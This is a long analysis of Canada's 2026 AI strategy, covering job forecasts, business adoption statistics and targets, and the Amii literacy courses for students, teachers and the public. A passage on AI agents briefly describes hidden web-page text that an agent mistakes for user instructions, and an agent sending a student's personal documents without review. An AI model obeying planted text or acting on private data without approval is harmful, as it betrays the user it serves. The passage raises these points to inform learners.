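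The critics are right that the strategy treats adoption as settled. The department says that adoption will drive AI's benefits. Although it wants workers to shape how AI enters their workplaces, none of the actions listed under its pillar on empowering Canadians would give them a say over whether an employer adopts AI. Still, lessons on spotting false answers and protecting private data are useful even to someone who distrusts AI, so it would be unfair to conclude that the courses are advertising. The government had not yet published the course content in June, so it was unclear how much of it consisted of such lessons.

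### 250,000 new jobs and 550,000 lost ones

The government also offers training as its main answer to fears about work. It promised up to 250,000 new jobs from AI adoption by 2031. Elsewhere in the same document the figure is "over 250,000", which makes it a minimum rather than a maximum. The department did not show how it arrived at either figure.

Signal49 Research, which also wrote the study of post-secondary leaders for Amii, had published a much gloomier forecast in January. Its *Understanding the Influence of AI on Employment* (2026) estimates how exposed the tasks in each job are to AI and other automation, how much productivity might rise, and how quickly employers are likely to adopt the technology. It projects an initial loss of about 550,000 jobs by 2030, a 2.6 percent drop in employment according to HRD's *AI to cost Canada 555,000 jobs by 2030 before rebounding*. In the model,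 employment then recovers and grows over the rest of a 20-year period as productivity gains spread through the economy.

The government counts the jobs that AI adoption would create without subtracting those it would destroy, while Signal49 forecasts a fall in total employment. Canada could therefore gain 250,000 AI-related jobs and still have fewer jobs overall in 2030. The long recovery in Signal49's forecast is consistent with the government's argument, but it would do little to help someone who graduates in 2028.

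Officials said they neither contested nor agreed with Signal49's forecast and would monitor displacement, and one said the government had modelled a high-adoption scenario, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Canada unveils a national AI strategy promising 250,000 jobs*. Solomon called the plan a "pro-worker job strategy". Pressed by an interviewer on job losses, he conceded that AI can be "disruptive" and emphasized the money for training and education. Melissa Lantsman, the Conservative deputy leader, did not believe a separate promise of 90,000 jobs and placements for young people, and said the country had lost more than 112,000 jobs since January. Half of the 90,000 would come from the Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs, so many of the positions would be temporary.

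So far, few Canadian firms report cutting jobs because of AI. Wyonch (2026), writing for the C.D. Howe Institute, a think tank, reports that 89.4 percent of businesses that integrated AI in 2025 saw no related change in employment, and about 70 percent of firms planning to adopt it expected no change. Wyonch also notes that researchers a decade ago put 35 to 42 percent of the labour force at high risk of automation, and that the potential to automate jobs rarely translates one for one into job losses. These points are a good reason to be cautious about Signal49's number, though AI has become far more capable since those older forecasts, and a count of firms gives a small shop the same weight as a bank.

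The damage may also show up in hiring before layoffs. The Bank of Canada found that people without work have had growing difficulty finding jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with less exposed ones. Workers in both kinds of occupation left or lost their jobs at about the same rate. This pattern would be expected if employers were using AI to avoid hiring beginners, but it does not prove that AI is the cause.

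Training looks weakest as a remedy here, because knowing how to use AI may help one graduate get a job ahead of another but does not add a vacancy unless employers are short of people with that skill. The subsidized placements do more to increase the number of openings, at least while they last. The department also promised to "assess" existing training for mid-career workers and expand what employers offer. KPMG, which sells AI training to companies, pointed out that the strategy adds no worker protections and no requirement to retrain anyone, so employers will decide how to handle the transition.

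## The target of 60 percent business AI adoption by 2034

Employers will also decide whether Canada reaches the strategy's boldest target, 60 percent of businesses using AI by 2034. The innovation department gave the starting point as "12 percent today", but that figure was a year old. Statistics Canada's *Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, second quarter 2026* (2026), published eight days before the strategy, put adoption at 19.2 percent. Adoption was therefore already ahead of the pace the target requires before the strategy could have had any effect.

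### What Statistics Canada counts

Both figures come from Statistics Canada's Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, a quarterly online questionnaire. In spring the agency asked businesses about their AI use over the past 12 months, and in summer about their plans for the next 12. The summer questionnaire, *Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, third quarter of 2026* (2026), uses the phrase "plan to use artificial intelligence (AI) in producing goods or delivering services" and gives machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. The agency describes past use in the same terms.

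Businesses that answer yes then choose from a list of AI types that includes large language models such as ChatGPT. A chatbot therefore counts if the firm uses it to make or deliver what it sells. A firm that uses one only to write a job advertisement should probably answer no, but the list also includes marketing automation, so owners may well disagree about which uses count.

The survey results apply to businesses with employees, so they exclude self-employed people who work alone. For the spring 2026 round, Statistics Canada drew a random sample of 21,105 establishments, balanced by region, industry and size, and 9,251 responded, according to its *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026).

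| Share of businesses (percent) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in the past 12 months (spring survey) | 6.1 | 12.2 | 19.2 |
| Planned to use AI in the next 12 months (summer survey) | 10.6 | 14.5 | 25.2 |

The last figure for plans comes from HCAMag's *Businesses leaders expect better business conditions, but hiring challenges remain* (2026). *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports that another 52.7 percent of businesses had no plans to use AI, which leaves about 22 percent undecided.

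In both years that can be compared, more businesses reported using AI in spring than had planned the previous summer to do so. If the pattern holds, more than a quarter of businesses will have used AI by spring 2027.

AI adoption varies widely by industry and location. In spring 2026, Statistics Canada found that 42.3 percent of businesses in information and cultural industries used AI, as did 40.4 percent in finance and insurance, 9.2 percent in construction, and 4.5 percent in agriculture, forestry and fishing. Urban businesses were about twice as likely to use it as rural ones (21.0 percent compared with 9.9 percent). The 60 percent target for all businesses is far above the current rate in information and cultural industries, the leading industry group.

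Statistics Canada ended the survey in August 2026, so this series will not continue to 2034. A new program, TechStat, will publish figures on business AI use from 2027. If its question is broader, the reported adoption rate could jump without any change in what firms do. The department took its baseline from the old survey and has not said whether it will use TechStat to judge if Canada has met the target.

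### How a looser definition moves the baseline

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes adoption in three ways in the strategy. It first gives the 12 percent figure as the share of businesses that "used AI to produce goods or services". It later describes the same figure as the one in eight businesses that have "formally integrated" AI into their operations, although the survey does not measure formal integration. The target is for 60 percent of businesses to "have adopted AI tools", which could include a firm that pays for a chatbot and uses it only for office work.

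The size of the increase needed depends on what counts as adoption. The department also writes that nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized businesses have experimented with generative AI. These businesses make up 99 percent of all Canadian businesses, so if experimenting counted as adoption, the baseline would be close to 50 percent. Canada would then need only about 10 more points in nine years, instead of 48.

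Some surveys would already put Canada past the target. KPMG surveyed 753 Canadian business leaders in 2025 and found that 93 percent of their organizations used AI, up from 61 percent a year earlier (Chouiekh, 2025, *Canadian businesses are adopting AI, but very few are seeing returns*). But Barchart reported that only 31 percent in the same survey had fully integrated generative AI across their core operations.

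Surveys with narrower questions give figures close to Statistics Canada's range. The federal Privacy Commissioner's survey found that the share of companies using AI for business operations rose from 6 to 16 percent in 2025, according to the Western Standard. The accounting firm BDO found 18 percent of businesses were actively building AI into their workflows, according to The Canadian Press' *AI not yielding meaningful return for nearly half of business leaders* (2026).

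BDO also suggested that some leaders may not notice they have AI, because it is increasingly built into ordinary business software. This could do more to meet the target than any government program. If accounting and scheduling products all contain AI by 2034, most firms could truthfully report using it, including many that never chose to adopt it.

None of these measures captures how much a firm uses AI or whether it benefits. Only 2 percent of the leaders in KPMG's survey said their organizations were seeing a return on generative AI, and BDO found that 46 percent were experimenting without a meaningful return. According to *StatCan’s first AI workforce survey* (Friesen, 2026), a quarter of workers who used generative AI applied it to almost none of their tasks. The Bank of Canada's *Canadian businesses’ use of AI* (2026) reports that many businesses are at an early stage of adoption and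 expect AI to affect their investment and employment only gradually. The government wants AI to raise productivity, but a country could reach 60 percent adoption by this count with very little productivity gain.

### Germany, France and the Nordic countries

The department presents the low baseline as a sign that Canada is behind. It puts AI adoption among small and medium-sized Canadian businesses at about 8 percent, compared with 18 percent in France, 26 percent in Germany and 29 to 42 percent in the Nordic countries.

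The 8 percent and 12 percent figures must come from different questions, years or groups of firms. Even if every large business used AI, an 8 percent adoption rate among the other 99 percent of businesses would put the national rate at only about 9 percent. A launch-day analysis, *Canada’s new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now*, compares the 12 percent figure, rather than the 8 percent, with the rates in Germany and France, which reduces the gap with France from 10 percentage points to 6.

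The department does not cite a survey for the European figures. They appear to come from the European Union's annual survey of technology use in business, which excludes firms with fewer than ten employees and counts AI used for any purpose, including administration. If they do, there are two possible reasons why Canada looks worse than it should, but only one is valid.

In Statistics Canada's 2026 results, 19.9 percent of businesses with one to four employees used AI, compared with 19.2 percent of all businesses, so leaving out these very small firms would lower Canada's figure slightly. The rate was higher, at 27.8 percent, for businesses with 100 or more employees, but there are too few of them to move the average much. The overall rate for businesses with 5 to 99 employees must therefore be below the average.

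The wording of the question probably matters more. A firm that uses AI only for bookkeeping would count in a survey about any use, but arguably not in one about producing goods or delivering services. The size of the real gap is uncertain because it is hard to know how many Canadian firms this affects. The Nordic lead is large enough that Canada is probably behind those countries on any definition. Whether Canada trails France is much less clear, particularly since the Canadian rate has risen by seven points since the baseline year and the French rate has presumably risen too.

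### Three paths from 12 to 60

The baseline is from mid-2025, nine years before a target date of mid-2034. The adoption rate Canada should have reached at any point in between depends on how one assumes adoption will grow.

If adoption rises from 12 to 60 percent in a straight line over nine years, it gains about 5.3 percentage points a year. If it grows by a constant percentage instead, the rate is about 19.6 percent a year, because 60 is five times 12 and the ninth root of five is about 1.196. On this second path, the yearly gains in percentage points start small and are largest at the end.

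New technologies more often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few non-users remain. A common formula for this curve is p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bt)), where p is the share of firms using AI, t is the number of years since mid-2025, a sets the starting level and b sets the speed. With a = −1.99 and b = 0.27, the curve starts at 12 percent, passes 50 percent around the end of 2032 and reaches about 61 percent in mid-2034.

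| Mid-year | Straight line | Constant growth | S-shaped curve | Statistics Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| 2026 | 17.3 | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.2 |
| 2028 | 28.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | |
| 2030 | 38.7 | 29.3 | 34.5 | |
| 2032 | 49.3 | 42.0 | 47.5 | |
| 2034 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.8 | |

The 2026 result is above all three. On the S-shaped curve, Canada would not have reached 19.2 percent until mid-2027. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the four-point lead over that curve. The margin of error for a simple random sample of 9,251 would be less than one point, though the survey's more complicated design probably makes it larger.

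If adoption kept growing by seven percentage points a year, as it did between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, it would reach 60 percent in early 2032. An S-shaped curve through the same two results would reach it in late 2029, but two results are little evidence for a curve. Such a curve also assumes that the odds of a business using AI (the share of businesses that use it divided by the share that don't) grow by the same percentage every year. Those odds more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, then rose by about 70 percent the following year, so growth has already slowed by this measure.

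The formula also assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI. In spring 2026, 40.0 percent of businesses said that AI was not relevant to what they produce or deliver, according to Statistics Canada. If those firms never changed their minds, every other business would have to use AI for Canada to reach the 60 percent target, and a curve with a ceiling of 60 percent approaches that level but never reaches it. With a ceiling of 70 percent, and based on the past year's growth, Canada would reach 60 percent in early 2031.

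The target looks achievable, and perhaps not very ambitious, provided that many of the firms that now call AI irrelevant change their minds. The old baseline makes the government's task look harder than it is, because adoption had already risen by seven of the 48 points before the strategy. From the spring 2026 level of 19.2 percent, Canada needs only 5.1 points a year. A fair measure of the strategy's effect would start from that level and account for how much adoption would have grown anyway.

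### Loans, regional money and a readiness tool

The government's direct support for adoption consists mainly of two sums of $500 million. One is for LIFT, through which the Business Development Bank of Canada, a federal bank for entrepreneurs, helps small and medium-sized businesses borrow to adopt AI tools. The other expands the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which the federal regional development agencies deliver. Part of that second sum is for commercialization, which helps companies that sell AI rather than firms learning to use it.

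The regional funding seems to have started in autumn 2026. In late October, *Ottawa expands AI support across the Prairies* (Kervin, 2026) described an expanded initiative for AI adoption in five sectors, which would also help Canadian AI companies find customers. This appears to be the Prairie part of the program.

The two sums are small for the number of firms. Canada has a little over a million businesses with employees, so going from 19 to 60 percent would require more than 400,000 of them to start using AI. Split among those firms, $1 billion is $2,000 to $2,500 each, and they would have to repay whatever they borrowed through LIFT. That would cover chatbot subscriptions for a small office, but not a custom system for a factory. The programs will instead give larger amounts to a small minority of firms, and the rest will either pay for AI themselves or not adopt it.

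Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada also promised an online "AI Literacy and Adoption Assessment tool". It is meant to help owners assess how ready their business is for AI, find practical uses for it, explore its likely effects at low risk and find federal programs. The tool is separate from the three courses and may be more useful to a business than any of them, because it is meant to start with the owner's own firm. The package also includes existing tax breaks for research and for investment in equipment, which probably matter most to firms that have already decided to invest.

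### Why firms don't plan to use AI

The department's "translation problem" rests on the 78 percent of firms that supposedly do not see how AI would benefit what they sell. The figure comes from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025), but it has a slightly different meaning there. Of the businesses with no plans to use AI, 78 percent chose the answer "AI is not relevant to the goods produced or services delivered". Businesses with no such plans made up two-thirds of all businesses.

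"Not relevant" is a judgment about the business, while not seeing the benefit suggests that the owner has missed a benefit that exists. The survey cannot show whether a roofer who says AI is irrelevant to roofing is right or has not considered software that estimates materials from an aerial photograph.

Some evidence suggests that the department is at least partly right. In 2026, businesses with one to four employees were about twice as likely to call AI irrelevant as those with 100 or more (41.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent). Some of that difference must come from the industries these businesses are in, but a large company is also more likely to have someone whose job includes looking for ways to use AI.

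The share of businesses that had no plans to use AI and called it irrelevant fell from about 52 percent in summer 2025 to about 42 percent a year later (both figures are calculated from the survey's results). Owners evidently changed their minds about AI's relevance before any of the three federal courses had launched, probably because the tools improved and they saw other people using them.

The table lists every specific reason that businesses without plans gave in 2025, with a judgment of what a general AI course could do about each. Businesses could give more than one reason.

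| Reason | Share of firms without plans (percent) | Could a general course help? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is not relevant to the firm's goods or services | 78.1 | Sometimes, if the owner has overlooked a use |
| Lack of knowledge of what AI can do | 11.3 | Yes |
| Concerns about privacy or security | 8.1 | Partly, though it could also add to them |
| AI is not mature enough | 7.6 | Yes, if the owner's impression is out of date |
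| Too expensive | 4.7 | No |
| Lack of skilled workers | 4.6 | Slowly, as students graduate |
| Concerns about bias | 3.2 | Partly, though it could also add to them |
| Lack of the necessary data | 3.0 | No |
| Laws prevent or restrict its use | 2.2 | No |
| Earlier use of AI disappointed | 1.5 | Perhaps, if the firm had used it badly |

About 7.5 percent of all businesses named lack of knowledge as a barrier, the one that a course addresses most directly. If a course reached all of these firms and led them to adopt AI, they would account for less than a fifth of the increase that the government wants from the 2025 baseline. Adding every firm that lacked skilled workers would bring the total to at most about 11 percent of all businesses.

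These figures may understate the problem. The questionnaire separates "not relevant" from the other reasons with the word "or", so a business that chose it apparently could not also report a lack of knowledge. An owner who knows very little about AI might easily choose "not relevant" because they have never heard of a use that would suit their business. Among the firms that gave another reason, at least half named a lack of knowledge. This lends some support to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* (2025), which reports that AI literacy experts consider gaps in timely, practical training the largest barrier to adoption. But an expert in AI literacy is likely to see a shortage of literacy, and few businesses describe their own situation that way.

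Even where an owner has missed a use for AI, a general course may be a poor remedy. At the launch of the strategy, Solomon said that people "need to see what AI does for them, not what AI is". A short course for everyone has to spend much of its time on what AI is. It can explain that AI finds patterns in images, but it is unlikely to show how that applies to roofs. The field-specific packages for colleges and the assessment tool seem better suited to connecting AI to particular kinds of work, as the department intends.

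Graduates could bring what they learn to the firms that hire them, but mostly to larger employers. Statistics Canada found that 32.8 percent of AI-using businesses with 100 or more employees had hired people with AI skills, compared with 8.2 percent of those with one to four employees. Similarly, 68.1 percent of the large AI-using businesses had trained their existing employees, compared with 24.0 percent of the smallest. Most of the smallest businesses evidently started using AI without hiring or training anyone for it, so a lack of formal training did not stop them.

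AI training could either ease or increase businesses' concerns about privacy and security. These were the most common barrier in 2026 after irrelevance, reported by 13.4 percent of all businesses, followed by cost at 10.6 percent. In information and cultural industries, where businesses use AI most, 30.9 percent reported privacy or security as a barrier and 20.9 percent reported a lack of skilled workers. Firms probably discover many of these obstacles only once they begin to use AI seriously. A good course would remove one cause for concern by teaching employees not to paste customers' records into a public chatbot. It would also tell cautious owners about risks they had not considered, and they might reasonably put off adopting AI until they had a safer product.

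## The September 2026 launch of the three courses

When the three federal courses launched in September 2026, Amii had described the student course in far more detail than the other two. All three are online and self-paced, with no instructor, according to *Canadians can sign up for the government's free AI basics course* (Mountjoy, 2026), which cites CBC News.

| | Essentials for Students | Essentials for Educators | Essentials for Canadians |
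|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Post-secondary students | Teachers from kindergarten to Grade 12 | Anyone |
| Length | 3 hours | Six chapters | About 90 minutes |
| Planned start | 21 September | 21 September for the first chapter, the rest through the fall | 4 December |
| Access | Through a college or university, or directly online | Openly online | Through community organizations first, openly online later |
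| Languages | English, with French due by 29 September | English and French | English and French |
| Assessment | A quiz and a badge in the earlier version | Not announced at launch | Not announced at launch |

According to BetaKit's *Canada unveils national AI literacy initiative*, Linke said the national program would follow the example of Amii's introductory training, which covers AI concepts, what AI can do and how to make informed decisions about using it. He said the aim was to give everyone a foundation, not to make everyone an expert. Solomon had said in the summer that Mila and the Vector Institute would also help with literacy programs, but at the launch it was unclear whether either would be involved in this one.

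### Three hours for students

Amii wrote Essentials for Students for people with little or no technical knowledge, in any field from the trades to the humanities. The course begins with basic concepts, explains harder ones with everyday analogies, and does not require students to master the technical terms. The course's two core practical skills are evaluating AI output critically and writing prompts (the instructions a person gives a chatbot).

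Saint Mary's University lists four topics for Module 0, the earlier version of the course: what AI is and is not, responsible and ethical use, writing effective prompts, and evaluating AI output. An even split of the three hours would give each topic 45 minutes, enough time to explain an idea and try it once or twice.

Member institutions still load the course into their own learning systems as a SCORM package, a standard type of file. The federal version also lets students take the course directly online, and it adds French. The Google-funded program supported only English, although the consortium already included two French-language colleges in Ontario, La Cité and Boréal.

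It is not entirely clear who can take the course directly. In its launch announcement, Amii offered the course to entry-level post-secondary students either directly or through participating campuses. But on its student page, Amii says the course is free for those whose institution belongs to the consortium, and the federal release mentions only access through member institutions. Students whose university has not joined may have to wait until it does. Only public institutions can join, so students at private career colleges could be excluded.

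In one step of the course, students look up the rules on AI at their institution and in their own courses. The closing slide includes a reminder in bold type to follow their instructor's policy. This is a sensible approach for a national course because the rules vary between classrooms. One instructor may allow students to brainstorm with a chatbot, while another treats this as cheating. The step is less useful when an instructor has no written policy, because the student learns only that she has to ask.

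Amii tells students that they "demonstrate AI literacy" by completing the course, and suggests that they will be able to discuss AI's capabilities and limits in job interviews. A badge like the one Saint Mary's gave for Module 0 shows an employer that someone completed a three-hour course, but it is little evidence of whether that person would notice a false figure in a report, which is presumably what the employer wants to know.

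### What the course takes from UNESCO

Amii says it based the course on UNESCO's 2024 AI Competency Framework for Students. UNESCO wrote the framework mainly for people who design school curricula. It has twelve competencies, one for each of three levels in four subject areas.

| Area | Understand | Apply | Create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred mindset | Human agency | Human accountability | Citizenship in the era of AI |
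| Ethics of AI | Embodied ethics | Safe and responsible use | Ethics by design |
| AI techniques and applications | AI foundations | Application skills | Creating AI tools |
| AI system design | Problem scoping | Architecture design | Iteration and feedback loops |

Human agency here means knowing that people design AI systems and should stay in control of them. Human accountability means accepting that a person who relies on AI for a decision is still responsible for it. Problem scoping means working out whether a problem needs AI and, if so, what the system should do. The three levels closely resemble the Canadian government's sequence of understanding, using and building AI.

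The student course can cover only part of this. Its three hours would allow 15 minutes for each of the twelve competencies, and Amii says the course leaves out code and engineering, which rules out most of the bottom row and the right-hand column. Its published topics fit best in the first two columns of the top three rows, but only loosely. For application skills, UNESCO expects students to learn something about data, algorithms and programming, while Amii's course concentrates on writing prompts.

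Amii links its section on critical evaluation to the UNESCO framework's call for students to assess sources of information, and its section on prompts to the framework's emphasis on interacting with AI effectively. Amii also says that nearly all accrediting bodies now require prompt writing as a basic professional skill, but it names none of them.

Amii also tells faculty that the framework makes the instruction "evidence-based", which is an overstatement. UNESCO's framework is a well-organized list of what students ought to learn, and a course can follow it closely and still teach the material badly. Evidence that the instruction works would have to come from testing students who took the course.

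### Checking a chatbot's claim

In a hypothetical example of critical evaluation, not taken from the course, a business student asks a chatbot how common AI is in Canadian companies. The chatbot answers, citing Statistics Canada, that about 12 percent of them use it.

The student should first identify what to check. The answer contains a number and a source, and it implies that the number is current and that "use AI" has an obvious meaning. She then goes to Statistics Canada's website instead of asking the chatbot whether it is sure, since a chatbot can fluently repeat an error. There she finds that 12.2 percent of businesses reported using AI in spring 2025. The number and the source are both real, and many students would stop here.

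If she looks for a later survey, she finds that the chatbot's figure was real but out of date, and that the share had risen to 19.2 percent by spring 2026. If she also reads the survey question, she learns that it covered AI used in producing goods or delivering services, and that the survey excluded self-employed people who work alone. She can then write that 19.2 percent of Canadian businesses with employees reported using AI this way in the 12 months before the spring 2026 survey.

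A better prompt would have asked for the latest Statistics Canada result, the survey date, the exact wording of the question and a link. A chatbot that can search the web would then probably have found the newer figure, and the link would have made it quicker to check. The student would still have needed to open the link, because chatbots sometimes cite pages that do not support their answers.

Checking one sentence this way takes perhaps ten minutes, so a student with a deadline can't check a whole essay and has to decide which claims matter enough to check. Amii suggests that faculty add examples from their own fields, since checking means testing the integrity of data in some subjects and verifying sources in others. Recognizing which claims are likely to be wrong requires knowledge of the subject, which a general AI course can't teach.

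### AI agents are missing from the outline

Amii's published descriptions of the three courses mention chatbots, prompts and AI output, but not AI agents. The lessons may still cover agents, and Amii could easily add a unit on them, since the courses are online. But if agents were a substantial part of the courses, Amii would probably have advertised it, given how many people now use them.

The omission could matter to a student who wants help applying for summer jobs. If a chatbot drafts her cover letter, she can correct it before anyone else sees it. An agent with access to her email and files might find ten openings, fill in the forms and send them to employers, with her date of birth and an old transcript attached, before she evaluates the output. She would need to decide beforehand which accounts the agent could open and which steps required her approval. She should also know that a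 web page can contain hidden text that an agent mistakes for instructions from its user.

The gap is also awkward for a government that has promised students access to agents. The UNESCO framework offers only partial help because it predates the wide use of agents, but its idea of human accountability applies well to a student whose agent sends the wrong document.

Some educators already wanted more than a basic course. Education News Canada's *Beyond literacy, students need to be fluent with AI* (2026) called for AI fluency and noted that many colleges and universities had been developing their own AI literacy teaching for three years. The federal course may serve mainly as a common starting point at those institutions.

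### Six chapters for teachers

Anyone can take the teachers' course online without joining a consortium. Amii planned to publish the first of the course's six chapters on 21 September and the other five during the fall. In their launch announcements, Amii and the innovation department did not name the chapters or estimate how long they would take. According to Amii's summary, the course covers technical basics, ethics, safety and governance. For a school, governance means matters such as who approves an AI tool and what happens to pupils' data. Amii also promises resources for schools, school districts and education ministries.

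The department said the course would include "classroom-ready resources". Amii has a separate and better-documented set of these in its learning kits. According to Amii's *AI Literacy for K-12 Educators*, each kit has a teacher's handbook, sample lesson plans, slides, learning tasks, assessments, videos and discussion prompts. There are now seven:

- Harnessing the Potential of ChatGPT, on large language models and their responsible use
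- AI in the Real World, on AI's effects on society
- Careers Reimagined, on how AI changes industries and careers
- Computer Science in the Age of AI, with projects for computer science classes
- AI for the Elementary Classroom, an introduction that concentrates on generative AI
- Ethics and Safety, also for elementary teachers
- AI in Junior High, on basic concepts and applications

Amii wrote the kits to fit Alberta's curriculum. A teacher in Nova Scotia can take the national course, but she would have to adapt an Alberta lesson plan to her province's requirements. Amii invites other provinces to make agreements similar to its agreement with Alberta, so the fuller support, including coaching and guest speakers, probably depends on whether a province pays for it.

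### Ninety minutes for everyone else

Essentials for Canadians is half as long as the student course. Amii describes it as a plain-language guide to how AI works, where it is useful and what can go wrong, including bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The course also has a civic focus. Amii says on its AI literacy page that essential AI knowledge helps people protect their privacy, separate fact from fiction and shape "how technology is used" in their communities.

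That last aim comes closest to answering the critics who wanted the public to have a say in whether to adopt AI. It was also timely. BetaKit reported at the launch that opposition to AI data centres was growing, that Alberta politicians had faced angry town halls about them, and that roughly half of Canadians saw AI as a potential threat to humanity. A civic course could help people at such meetings ask better questions about a proposed data centre. The short description did not make clear whether this course would do so, and 90 minutes leaves little time to teach this after the basics.

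Amii planned to have community organizations in urban, rural and remote areas offer the course first, then use their feedback to prepare an open version for a public website. This makes sense for people who are unlikely to look for an online course themselves. A librarian can sit with someone who has trouble using a computer, and can tell Amii which parts confused people. At first, though, access depends on whether a participating organization is nearby. Cole reported that Solomon told BetaKit in November that the December course was for "every Canadian—my mom; anybody".

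The government also pointed workers to short AI courses meant to help them adapt as AI changes their jobs. Employment and Social Development Canada lists the courses in the Training Finder on Job Bank, the federal website for job listings. Mountjoy wrote that Essentials for Canadians would be available there, but in the innovation department's release the Job Bank courses are separate from Amii's three. The release doesn't include the names of the Job Bank courses or who teaches them. Training for a particular occupation would probably be more useful than a general introduction to someone worried about losing a job, but the launch announcements don't show how many of the Job Bank courses are occupation-specific.

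### A million students by when?

When they launched the initiative, neither the department nor Amii said how long it would take to reach one million students. Amii writes on its program page that federal support expands coverage from an "annual target" of 125,000 to over a million students, and a quick reader could take this to mean a million a year. The department was also more cautious than Amii, expecting to reach "up to" a million students rather than "over" a million.

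The figure of one million students is much more likely to be a total by 2031 than a yearly number. The federal funding runs from 2026 to 2031, and Amii gives 2031 as the date for its teacher goal. Canada's public colleges and universities have a little over two million students, so a million a year would mean teaching almost half of them every year. Since most students would take an introductory course only once, the program would run out of students who hadn't taken it within a few years.

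The federal goal of a million students over five years averages 200,000 a year, 60 percent more than the earlier Google-funded target of 125,000 a year. The increase looks much larger if one compares the five-year total with the old annual target.

If about half a million people start a college or university program each year, a million students is 40 percent of everyone who starts over five years. Voluntary enrolment seems unlikely to produce that many, so large institutions would probably have to make the course part of orientation or a required first-year class.

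Amii seems to count students as "reached" even if it hasn't taught them anything. It says on its AI literacy page that Google's support "has already helped us reach 858,000 post-secondary students" with foundational AI training as of September 2026. The year before, Amii had planned for about 9,000 students by May 2026, and it is very unlikely that 95 times as many had taken the course four months later. The 61 institutions then in the consortium had more than 900,000 students, so the 858,000 is probably a slightly older count of everyone enrolled at a member institution.

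If the government counted in the same way, the initiative would have been 86 percent of the way to its goal before it started, and adding a few more large universities could take the count past a million even if no more students opened the course. The department has not said whether it will count this way. The simplest way to rule it out would be to publish the number of students who finish.

### From 3,000 teachers to more than 50,000

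The goal for teachers rose almost seventeenfold in three months. Global News reported in June that schools would get their training through CanCode, but the September goal is for Amii's programs.

The two goals probably describe different things. The smaller one was for teachers who would receive training and classroom materials, which takes staff time for each group, while the larger one includes anyone who uses an open online course. About 36 percent of the teachers Amii had trained by September had access to its kits. If that proportion held for 50,000 teachers, about 18,000 would get classroom materials.

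Canada's public schools have about 420,000 educators, so 50,000 teachers is roughly one in eight. If they were spread evenly, most schools might have someone who has taken the course, but the distribution will be uneven because one school board could enrol hundreds of teachers at once for staff training while another ignores the material.

Amii also reports more than 184,000 learning kits "deployed", or about 78 for every teacher with access to them. A teacher wouldn't need that many, so Amii is probably counting the pupils in those teachers' classes.

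### How a course can cost $12 a learner

The $13 million works out to about $12.40 for each of the 1.05 million students and teachers the government hopes to reach. Including people who take the public course would lower this average.

This is possible because nearly all the cost of an online course comes before the first learner starts. Amii has to write and translate the lessons, build the quizzes and keep everything up to date, but each additional learner costs almost nothing. The average cost per learner therefore depends mostly on how many people take the courses. With 100,000 learners instead of 1.05 million, the same $13 million would come to $130 each.

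For a rough comparison, Amii's commercial platform costs $139 a year and includes 12 hours of structured lessons, according to Amii, or a little under $12 an hour. At that rate, a three-hour course would cost about $35. The government is paying about a third of that per learner, which seems plausible for a bulk purchase of an existing course.

Training with more individual support costs far more. Amii says it has $10.4 million from the federal government to train more than 6,000 energy workers, which is about $1,700 a person, or 140 times as much. The energy program is presumably longer and more closely tied to the workers' jobs. Twelve dollars a person doesn't cover an instructor to answer questions or someone to review students' work and explain their mistakes.

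Others also contribute money and time that the $13 million doesn't include. Google's grant paid for the first version of the student course. Colleges have to install the course and help students who get stuck, and libraries have to find staff and computers. The largest contribution is probably learners' time. A million students taking a three-hour course would spend three million hours on it. If the teachers' course took six hours and a teacher's time was worth $50 an hour, 50,000 teachers would spend $15 million worth of time on it, more than the whole federal contribution.

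At $12 per person, the courses would still be worthwhile if they helped even a small share of learners avoid one serious mistake, such as pasting a patient's records into a public chatbot. But the cost is that low only if the million people counted all learned something. If most of them only attend a college that offers the course, the cost per person who learned something is much higher, and nobody can calculate it.

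### What officials have said they will count

At the launch, the department and Amii gave two numerical goals and one other source of information:

- the number of post-secondary students reached, up to one million
- the number of educators reached, more than 50,000 by 2031
- feedback from community organizations on the first version of the public course

The feedback should help Amii improve the course. Neither goal measures what people learned, and the department and Amii announced no completion target, skills test or follow-up survey.

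This fits with Linke telling Cole that he had agency in mind rather than a specific metric. He also said that Amii tries to start from what each group needs to succeed. A nurse and a retired farmer need to know different things about AI, so a single national score is hard to design, but Amii could still set a separate standard for each course.

Amii already has most of the material for one. On its AI literacy page, it lists five things an AI-literate person can do:

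- understand what AI is and where it appears in daily life
- use AI tools safely and with an awareness of their limits
- evaluate AI output for accuracy, bias and possible harm
- act responsibly, with ethical and social effects in mind
- take part confidently in decisions about AI at work and in society

At least the first three are easy to turn into tasks. To test the third, Amii could give students ten chatbot answers, some with errors, before the course and a different ten afterwards, and compare how many errors they caught. The last is closest to what Linke means by agency and is the hardest to test. Amii could survey students about how confident they feel, but their confidence wouldn't show whether they were right.

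Amii reports an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 from more than 11,000 reviews of its courses, or fewer than one review for every 100 of the 1.3 million learners it says it has reached worldwide. It also credits its training with $300 million in productivity gains for Canada, but the page where it gives that figure does not show how Amii calculated it.

Better data on the student course may already exist. A learning system that runs a SCORM package can record who opened it, who finished and how they scored on the quiz. Dozens of colleges and universities hold those records, so Amii would have to ask them for the data, ideally as anonymous totals. Amii could make sharing it a condition of joining the consortium.

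## The rollout since September 2026

By early December 2026, about eleven weeks after the student and teacher courses opened, neither Amii nor the innovation department appears to have published how many people had taken them. The best available measure of progress is the number of colleges and universities that have joined the consortium, which gives some idea of how many students could take the course.

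### Who has joined

Amii's member list had 68 names in early December. The University of British Columbia appeared twice, because its Okanagan campus had its own entry, and the University of Toronto appeared three times, so the list covered 65 different institutions.

| Province or territory | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Ontario | 24 |
| Alberta | 19 |
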